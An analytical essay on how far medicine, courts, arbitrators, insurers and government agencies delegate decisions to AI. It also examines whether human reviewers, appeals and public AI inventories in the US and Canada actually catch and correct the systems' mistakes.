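In medicine, the accuracy argument for delegating to AI now looks strongest in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to decide what questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

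By comparison, even the furthest-reaching permissions in the United States are very limited. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a state trial that began in October. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample. Another Utah trial lets Doctronic's AI renew doctors' prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

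Part of the gap is reasonable. A simulated patient doesn't leave out an embarrassing symptom, and nobody gets hurt if the diagnosis is wrong. The two kinds of evidence also concern different tasks, since a good diagnostician may still prescribe badly. These are reasons to run careful trials of AI diagnosis, but they don't explain why there are so few.

The law is the most obvious obstacle. American states allow only licensed people to practice medicine, and Utah had to relax its rules before the trials could start. Once it did, companies came forward quickly. Liability seems to matter less than people often suppose, at least for simple prescriptions, since Doctronic found an insurer willing to cover its AI for malpractice. Patients' distrust may be a bigger problem. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on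 AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Most of them had little experience with AI then, and their answers may change if the alternative is a three-week wait for an appointment.

The use of automated eye tests indicates what happens when the legal obstacles to delegation are gone. In 2018 the FDA approved IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a primary care office whether to refer the patient, without a specialist looking at the pictures. Its maker accepted liability for the results, and insurers later got a billing code for the test. Even so, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for such tests in roughly five years, in a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes.

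Law probably explains why doctors keep most decisions, but cost and habit limit delegation even where the law allows it. For example, a clinic has to buy a camera and train someone to use it, which may not pay if it tests only a few patients a week. Abbott's theory is compatible with the legal explanation, because licensing laws are one way a profession keeps its work. The theory would be hard to defend if many states gave AI broad powers to prescribe despite objections from medical associations.

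The contents of Utah's list need a different explanation. Renewals and acne creams are cheap, common and fairly safe, so a mistake usually does little harm. They are also the kind of work Abbott would expect doctors to lose first, since getting from the complaint to the treatment takes little reasoning.

### Judges who sign and arbitrators who share

Judges have kept more control than almost any other profession. In England and Wales, official guidance makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name, however they prepared it. In Colombia, a judge consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that AI can't replace a judge, but it let his decision stand because he had reached it before consulting ChatGPT.

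Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had no project to build a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, contrary to a much-repeated story. In Germany, a Frankfurt court tested a more modest program, called Frauke, for cases in which passengers claim fixed compensation of €250 to €600 for delayed flights. Frauke suggests standard passages for the judgment, but the judge still decides the case and picks the text.

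Chinese courts have gone further while keeping a similar formal rule. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court declared that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however much the technology improves. Since 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen has used a language model at many stages of a case, including drafting judgments. Courts in Jiangsu province have used software that warns when a planned judgment departs too far from those in similar cases. A heavy caseload can explain the drafting, but the warnings don't save judges any work. They help senior officials supervise judges, so the control explanation fits them better.

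Judges elsewhere can also delegate by accident. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors, and later told a senator that their staff had used AI to help draft them. Both judges said the orders had gone out before their offices' usual review.

Private dispute resolution is more open to machines. eBay has handled about 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, most of them without involving its staff. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that don't need a hearing. The AI reads the documents and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change. Both sides have to agree to use it.

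An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so two builders who want a cheap answer to an invoice dispute can accept a machine's reasoning. A court decides cases for people who never agreed to be there, so they need some other reason to accept the result. Porter would expect judges to have the standing that makes people accept their decisions, and therefore to resist fixed rules.

Public trust alone doesn't explain why American judges still haven't handed their rulings over to AI. Gallup found in 2024 that only 35% of Americans had confidence in their courts, a record low. Constitutional law and the fact that only other judges can overrule them seem to protect judges.

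### Who can say no

The explanations fit some of these groups much better than others.

| Group | What it has delegated | Best explanation | Awkward fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Most coding, some research | Cost, speed and competition | People still steer most of Google's code changes |
| Health insurers | Approvals, and perhaps refusals in practice | Cost, with patients paying for many mistakes | Some states require a clinician to refuse |
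| Employers | The first cut of applicants | Cost, with applicants paying for mistakes | Avoiding blame predicts the same pattern |
| Doctors | Renewals, acne creams, an eye test | Professional control, backed by law | Few clinics use the eye test, though they may |
| Judges | Some drafting | Legal standing; in China, also control of judges | American courts resist despite low public trust |
| Arbitrators | Drafts in simple disputes | Cost, with the parties' consent | A person still reviews the draft |

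Porter's theory explains the groups that hold out better than those that delegate. Doctors and judges have the standing that he thought lets experts keep their discretion, but AI developers and employers gave theirs up without being pushed by distrust. The groups also differ in who can veto delegation. Engineers and recruiters work for managers who can reorganize their jobs, whereas a hospital or justice ministry usually needs a change in the law before it can take a decision away from a doctor or judge.

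## Does a human reviewer still decide?

Insurers, welfare agencies and hospitals that use AI usually say that a person makes the final decision, and some laws require it. But a person who signs every decision may correct very few of the system's mistakes.

### What a reviewer needs

A caseworker's software might recommend refusing food assistance because it counted overtime that the applicant won't earn again. To catch the mistake, she needs time to open the file and access to the pay slips themselves, because a summary by the same software would repeat the mistake. She also needs to know the overtime rules well enough to trust her own reading. To correct the mistake, she needs the authority to change the result and a manager who won't hold it against her. An office that ranks its staff by cases closed per hour discourages overrides even if it allows them, because agreeing takes one click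 and disagreeing takes a written explanation.

Lacking any one of these can defeat the review. An expert with full authority still can't check a pay slip in two seconds.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months in 2022, its doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for each test or treatment. If it wasn't, the request went to a company doctor, who signed refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

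Doctors can get through 300,000 refusals in 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but at ten minutes each they would need 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. An ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, roughly the price of the tests in question. Cigna had therefore often found it cheaper to pay for the tests, and the refusals saved money partly because nobody reviewed them properly.

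Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple matching software, not AI. It said the software covered about 50 low-cost procedures and that the refusals made up less than 1% of the company's claims. It also said that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that most patients paid nothing extra. The statement gave no other figure for the time doctors spent.

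This reply is partly reasonable, because if the list is right, a doctor who spends longer comparing codes won't change much. But a list can't allow for an unusual patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found that the test was justified.

A federal judge let part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna go ahead, citing the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The August *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that lawyers were still questioning witnesses, with a trial date in November 2027.

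### Ten minutes or ten seconds

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Assume that a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case catches 70% of the mistakes, and one who spends ten seconds catches 10%. (These percentages are guesses for illustration.) The slower reviewer leaves 15 wrong decisions and the faster one leaves 45.

The slow review takes 167 hours and costs $7,500 at $45 an hour. The fast one takes less than three hours and costs $125. Each mistake caught costs about $214 in the slow review and $25 in the fast one. A manager who looked only at that figure would choose the fast review, although it leaves three times as many people with a wrong decision.

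Reviewers also change decisions that were right. If the system gets a fraction *e* of *N* cases wrong, and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the mistakes but wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of the correct decisions, the number of wrong decisions left is

*N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

The table assumes that the slow reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions and the fast one overturns none.

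| System's error rate | Review per case | Mistakes missed | Mistakes added | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | Ten seconds | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 5% | Ten minutes | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 1% | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | Ten minutes | 3 | 20 | 23 |

With the better system, the same careful reviewer more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. She helps only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*), which is harder to satisfy as *e* falls.

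Her catch rate would probably fall too. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Believing that defects are rare may have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of which 30% contained a defect. They checked at least some facts in all 40 reviews when told the true rate, but in only 11 of 40 when told it was 3%. The reviewers seem to have been AI models, so the result is only weak evidence about people.

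### Green's case against relying on review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument that human review mostly fails. Green collected 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

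Green thinks none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Discretion helps only if people override the system at the right moments, and he cites evidence that they usually don't. London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people were jailed, and several studies found the judges treated Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

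Policies that ask for "meaningful" review generally want reviewers to understand the system, weigh all the evidence and be free to disagree. Green replies that most reviewers are already free to disagree. Explanations of a system's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces but doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The basic difficulty is that agencies ask their staff to spot the mistakes of a system they bought because it predicts better than those staff do.

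Green's other objection is that a promise of human review makes a poor system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of re-arrest, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy remain. The court used a judge's discretion to make the score acceptable, which reverses the pattern in Porter's history, where experts used numbers to make their judgment acceptable to outsiders.

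Before agencies use a system, Green wants them to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned review works, and then get public approval. He also argues that an agency should fix or drop a system that needs many overrides. This second requirement seems too strong. A system can be very good at ordinary pay slips and bad at self-employed income, and an agency could sensibly keep it for pay slips and have staff handle self-employed income.

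Even a careful reviewer cannot catch some mistakes. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that by the time a person sees an output, designers have already chosen the system's goals and data. For example, an official who checked a Robodebt calculation could have found the arithmetic correct and still missed the mistake, which was to average a year's income.

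### When do people defer?

Much of the newer evidence suggests that people defer to machines selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants got a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and the first group was no more likely to follow it. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it was unfavorable to a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

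The ethnic pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, which was run with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If reviewers do correct mistakes about some groups more than others, an office's overall override share won't show it, so auditors should calculate the share separately for each group.

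Medical experiments have found much stronger deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

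NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. ChatGPT's advice was error-free for one group, but the researchers had planted serious errors in it for the other. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. The difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better with no AI.

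In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

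The most informative cases for oversight are the 48 in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians had good reason to take citations seriously, since CORA was right much more often when its sources supported it. But as AI improves, reviewers will probably have the most trouble catching wrong answers that come with a convincing source.

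A doctor working with a model may also do no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomized trials. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The combination didn't reliably beat the AI alone in either of the later trials. On test cases like these, the physicians apparently didn't correct enough of the model's mistakes to outweigh the ones they added.

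### Fewer people to do the reviewing

People are still the main check on most AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, which found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. Human evaluators cost money, and government agencies that have cut staff may struggle to provide them.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". He blamed cutbacks in staff and contract support, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back.

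According to Rojas, an agent should have "minimal privileges" and a minimal role. It should run without a person only if the agency has a good system for managing risk, has analyzed its networks, and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. Rojas also said the agency should monitor its networks and tools continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favor of keeping humans in the loop.

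These are sensible precautions for computer security, which is Rojas's job. They limit what an agent can break or steal, but they wouldn't reveal that it had misread a farmer's loan application. His department also oversees food assistance, where he announced no change to the merit-staff rule. A staff shortage can still weaken review there, because the remaining caseworkers have less time for each file.

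The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, made deep staffing cuts in 2025. *New GSA Guide Details Strategies for Eliminating Administrative Burdens* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency published the Elimination, Optimization and Automation Playbook, a guide to reducing administrative work. Automating a pointless form instead of eliminating it creates outputs that someone ought to check.

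By August the agency was trying to hire again (Heckman, 2026, *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce*). In November its purchasing arm said it wanted 1,000 new employees, with an emphasis on entry-level jobs (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). The cuts may not be permanent, but new staff may be weaker reviewers than the people they replace. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, junior trainees and non-specialists are the most likely to agree with wrong AI outputs.

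Veterans Affairs officials said in July 2026 that AI won't replace the people who process veterans' claims, while Democrats in Congress worried about staffing levels. Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported that the department's claims technology was producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Both sides could be right, since the department can keep a person on every claim and still give that person too little time. Congress would learn more if the department published the minutes spent per claim and the share of outputs that staff correct than it does from a promise not to replace anyone. The complaints are mildly encouraging in one respect, because they suggest that some employees still notice mistakes.

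### Review that works

The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect and staff decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when the score didn't match them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites another study of the same office, which compared the shares of Black and white children whose cases were sent for investigation. The gap was 9% when staff made the decisions and would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone.

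Specialists can also resist bad advice about images. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's suggestion was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. The radiologists in the mammogram study could also see the images but did far worse, so access to the evidence isn't enough to protect against bad advice. They may have done worse partly because the study was designed to build trust in the AI before introducing wrong suggestions.

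Green thinks some designs deserve testing, such as having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Recording a decision first may work better if reviewers must explain any change in writing, or if a colleague settles disagreements between reviewer and system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people relied on automation less when they had to answer for their decisions and more when they were short of time.

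An agency can free up time by reviewing fewer cases. In the earlier example, the system made 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If it can flag 200 doubtful cases that include 40 of those mistakes, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flagged case will work for 33 hours, catch 28 mistakes and leave 22. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would leave 15 mistakes, but it would take five times as long and include 950 correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly change, instead of 160. Selective review depends on how well the system can identify decisions that might be wrong, which its average accuracy doesn't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

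The choice of reviewer also matters. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. An agency that knew which of its staff could improve on the algorithm would have good reason to give them the doubtful cases.

To find out whether its reviewers still decide, a welfare office would need to compare decisions made with and without the system. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection trial in which workers saw an algorithm's risk scores for one randomly assigned group of households but not for the other. They otherwise handled the cases in nearly the same way. A welfare office could run a similar trial with a few hundred claims.

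## Can outsiders see and challenge the decisions?

When a caseworker misses a system's mistake, the person harmed may be the only one with a reason to look for it. To get it corrected, she has to notice that the decision is wrong, get a reason specific enough to dispute, and appeal before the deadline. Even if she wins, the agency may correct only her case.

### From a mistake to its correction

Suppose a state refuses the warehouse worker food assistance because its software counted overtime she won't earn again. If the refusal letter gives the monthly income the state used, she can compare it with her pay slips and find the mistake without knowing that the state used software. If the letter says only that her income is too high, she may well believe it. Knowing about the software matters more for other people, such as a lawyer who learns that it averages everyone's overtime and can then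 look for the same mistake in thousands of cases.

The US agency that handles asylum claims uses a text-analysis tool to flag some applications for extra scrutiny, but it doesn't tell applicants when they have been flagged. Its officers need special authorization before they can raise the tool's findings in an interview. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) draws on records about the tool that legal groups obtained by suing. Suppose the tool flags a woman's statement because the person who prepared it used similar wording for other clients. She could easily explain this, but she may never get the chance. Secrecy may help the agency catch people who copy invented stories, but it also stops honest applicants from clearing themselves.

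A successful challenge doesn't always help other people in the same position. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for more than two years after a tribunal member ruled against its method of calculating debts, because the ruling settled only one person's debt.

### Refusals that few patients appeal

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of people on Medicare. Doctors often need a plan's approval before they treat a patient. Insurers use AI to help review these requests, but the published figures don't show which refusals involved AI.

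KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least partly. (The inspector general's 2018 report put appeals at about 1%, but it also counted refusals to pay for care that patients had already received.)

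Out of 1,000 refusals, then, patients and doctors appealed 115 and insurers reversed 93. Nobody appealed the other 885. How well appeals correct mistakes depends on how many of those 885 would also have succeeded. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *q* the share of the remaining refusals that insurers would have reversed if anyone had asked. The fraction of reversible refusals that appeals correct is

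*ar* / [*ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*].

| Share of unappealed refusals that insurers would have reversed on appeal (*q*) | Reversible refusals nobody appealed, per 1,000 | Fraction corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 51% |
| 20% | 177 | 34% |
| 40% | 354 | 21% |
| 80.7% | 714 | 11.5% |

The last row assumes that people appeal refusals at random. This is probably too pessimistic, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But even if only one in ten of the unappealed refusals was reversible, appeals corrected only about half of all reversible refusals.

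Appeals work well for the people who file them, but a success rate above 80% suggests that many good cases were never appealed. If people appealed their strongest cases first and then moved on to more doubtful ones, the success rate would fall as the number of appeals grew.

Requests for a stay in a skilled nursing facility are a more extreme example. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes two reports by the health department's inspector general.

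| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers refused far more of the requests for long-term hospitals, but people appealed twice as often and usually lost, so more of those refusals were probably defensible. The inspector general wrote that the reversal rate for nursing facilities "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed", according to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The hospital association AHA notes that NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processed half of all nursing-facility requests. NaviHealth refused 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of the refusals that people appealed.

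A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. The doctor may have left a document out of the first request and sent it with the appeal. KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse a refusal to avoid the next stage, when an independent reviewer hears the case and a loss can lower the plan's public quality rating. If so, some refusals stand only because nobody appeals them.

Insurers don't seem to have learned much from their reversals. They overturned more than eight in ten appealed refusals every year from 2019 to 2024. That share would probably have fallen if they had changed the practices that led to those refusals.

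The reversal rate may have fallen since. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found a rate of 67% for 2025, but only for standard requests at the six largest insurers, so the two years aren't directly comparable. The new federal reporting rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected 1,000 or received none. Without the number of appeals, nobody can do the calculation above for 2025.

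Comparing reversal rates between programs can be misleading. In the same data, insurers on the federal marketplace reversed 43% of appealed refusals, compared with 67% for Medicare Advantage insurers. But Medicare Advantage plans must automatically send any refusal they uphold to an outside reviewer, and marketplace plans don't have to. The inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look harder at appeals. Their higher rate may partly reflect more careful review of appeals rather than worse refusals.

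### What the American inventory leaves out

Lawyers, reporters and researchers can find mistakes that individual people miss, but they have to know which systems exist. Their main source is the federal inventory, which listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* exempts the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and AI in national security systems at any other agency. The Pentagon must still report when it waives the safeguards for a high-impact system.

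The usual reason for such exemptions is that an enemy who knows what a system looks for can evade it. That is a good reason to hide how a missile defense identifies its targets, but a weaker one for hiding how often analysts reject a targeting system's suggestions.

Other agencies can leave a use out of the public list if freedom-of-information law would let them withhold it, but they can't do so to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. They can also report 20 common uses together, such as sorting email or summarizing long reports, because OMB considers it impractical to list ordinary office software separately. This is mostly sensible, though summarizing a case file can involve a judgment that readers don't see, such as whether to count overtime. Agencies must still list high-impact uses separately, but this depends on their recognizing which uses are high-impact.

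### Homeland Security's entries

According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, listed 238 AI uses in its inventory. It classed 55 as high-impact and 134 as not. The other 49 were of a kind that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the department decided they weren't, so they don't need the extra testing, impact assessment and appeal process that high-impact uses require.

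In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and ICE, its immigration enforcement agency, fail to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. They think the public can't assess the risks of specific systems from the entries in the department's AI inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The same article reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found in February that the inventory contained the required information.

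The two findings are compatible because an agency can complete a form without disclosing much. ICE agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Asked on the form whether anyone monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. ICE adds that it doesn't own, train or test the matching models, which another part of the department runs. GAO can confirm that ICE answered the question, but someone the app has misidentified can't learn from the answer how often that happens.

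An audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses that officials had kept off the public inventory without formally justifying the omission, according to EconoTimes. Mackler reports that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the inventory listed 23.

Revisions can remove information too. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes an update from July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for applying safeguards. The department filled in most of the missing sections. But it also stopped classifying a tool for checking travelers' identities as high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed for the tool. ICE moved its license-plate reader back to "pilot", a status with looser rules, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. The inventory also included, for the first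 time, a translation tool for immigration interviews that ICE had been using for a year.

When the department does give reasons for a low rating, it usually cites human involvement in the decision. Its ELITE tool extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records to help ICE find people to arrest, and the department says that officers check each lead before acting. It says that its surveillance towers on the border only alert agents to a person or vehicle. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude also argues that nobody can unsee an output, so it always affects what an officer does next.

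Froude's point about the towers is persuasive, but under the broader argument almost any search tool would count as high-impact. The override share would be a better test. The department could calculate it for ELITE from its own records, but outsiders can't.

The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy in the fall of 2026. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), the new policy keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any rule in the policy, including the bans. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and an ICE spokesperson said the agency's use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that waivers don't require independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or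 an end date. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary when they waive OMB's safeguards, but that requirement apparently doesn't cover extra rules the department set for itself, such as the surveillance ban.

### Hiring tools and unrecorded prompts

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, told other agencies that most AI used in hiring isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that this includes tools that evaluate applicants. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been applying the high-impact rules to any use of AI in hiring. OPM reasons that the AI isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, because the decision then has its own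 justification.

OPM's argument is better than saying that a person signed the form, because it depends on what the official does. But without the safeguards, an agency doesn't have to test whether its officials review anything independently. The argument is also much weaker for people the software rejects first than for those an official considers. Nobody independently reviews those rejections, so by OPM's reasoning the tool should count as the principal basis for them.

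Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that the safeguards might not cover a tool that greatly affects who gets hired.

The National Archives, which decides what records agencies must keep, advised the same month that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record (Will 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Agencies must keep AI material that they rely on to make a decision, use for official business or circulate to others. They don't have to keep material for employees' "personal convenience", such as private meeting notes or unused query results. The Archives says no single rule would suit every agency, so each must judge its own material.

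Suppose a benefits officer asks a chatbot whether irregular overtime counts as income, reads the answer, and types the conclusion in her own words. Few people would want the government to store every discarded draft, but under the memo she should keep this exchange because she relied on it. Only she knows it took place, so if she treats it as a private note, the applicant's lawyer will find a decision that seems to be entirely the officer's own. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create such records shield their decisions from oversight. Will cites an official's count of more than 3.4 million government users of AI in May, too many for anyone to check by hand.

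### Canada's register and its visa queue

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, partly to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. Das, Tessono and colleagues studied all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies, in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). They counted the entries by user, status and supplier, then coded how the descriptions treated the algorithm, the office's procedures and the judgment of its staff.

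Das and colleagues found that departments use 86% of the systems in the register internally, for efficiency. The entries describe the technology but include little about how much freedom staff have to disagree with it, what training they get, or how they handle uncertain results. The researchers conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can learn that a system exists but not how to dispute what it does to them.

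An "internal" tool can still affect the public, so the 86% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Only officials use software that ranks benefit claims for checking, but the claimants selected have to find the documents. Das and colleagues read the register but didn't observe the offices, so staff may regularly question a system even if its entry has little detail. Since 2019, a separate Canadian rule has required departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems. A lawyer could learn more from a good assessment than from the register.

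The published description of Canada's visa triage tool may be little help to an applicant. The tool finds low-risk tourists eligible and leaves everyone else to an officer, which takes longer. Applicants in the slower group don't learn which facts put them there, so they can't correct them.

If the officer refuses her application for a holiday visit, she has no ordinary appeal. She can apply again or ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision, which usually means hiring a Canadian lawyer from abroad. If she wins, another officer normally decides the application again, but the triage rules stay the same.

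The court has also paid little attention to software that assists an officer. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the department's use of Chinook, a different program that helps officers process files. The judge answered that an officer had made the decision, and that the question was whether it was reasonable. Under this approach, the court can overturn a bad refusal but has little reason to ask whether the same software has affected thousands of other cases.

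### What the law lets people demand

In late 2026, most legal rights in this area depend on whether a machine decided alone.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A system decides alone, or its output plays a determining role | An explanation, and usually human review and a chance to contest |
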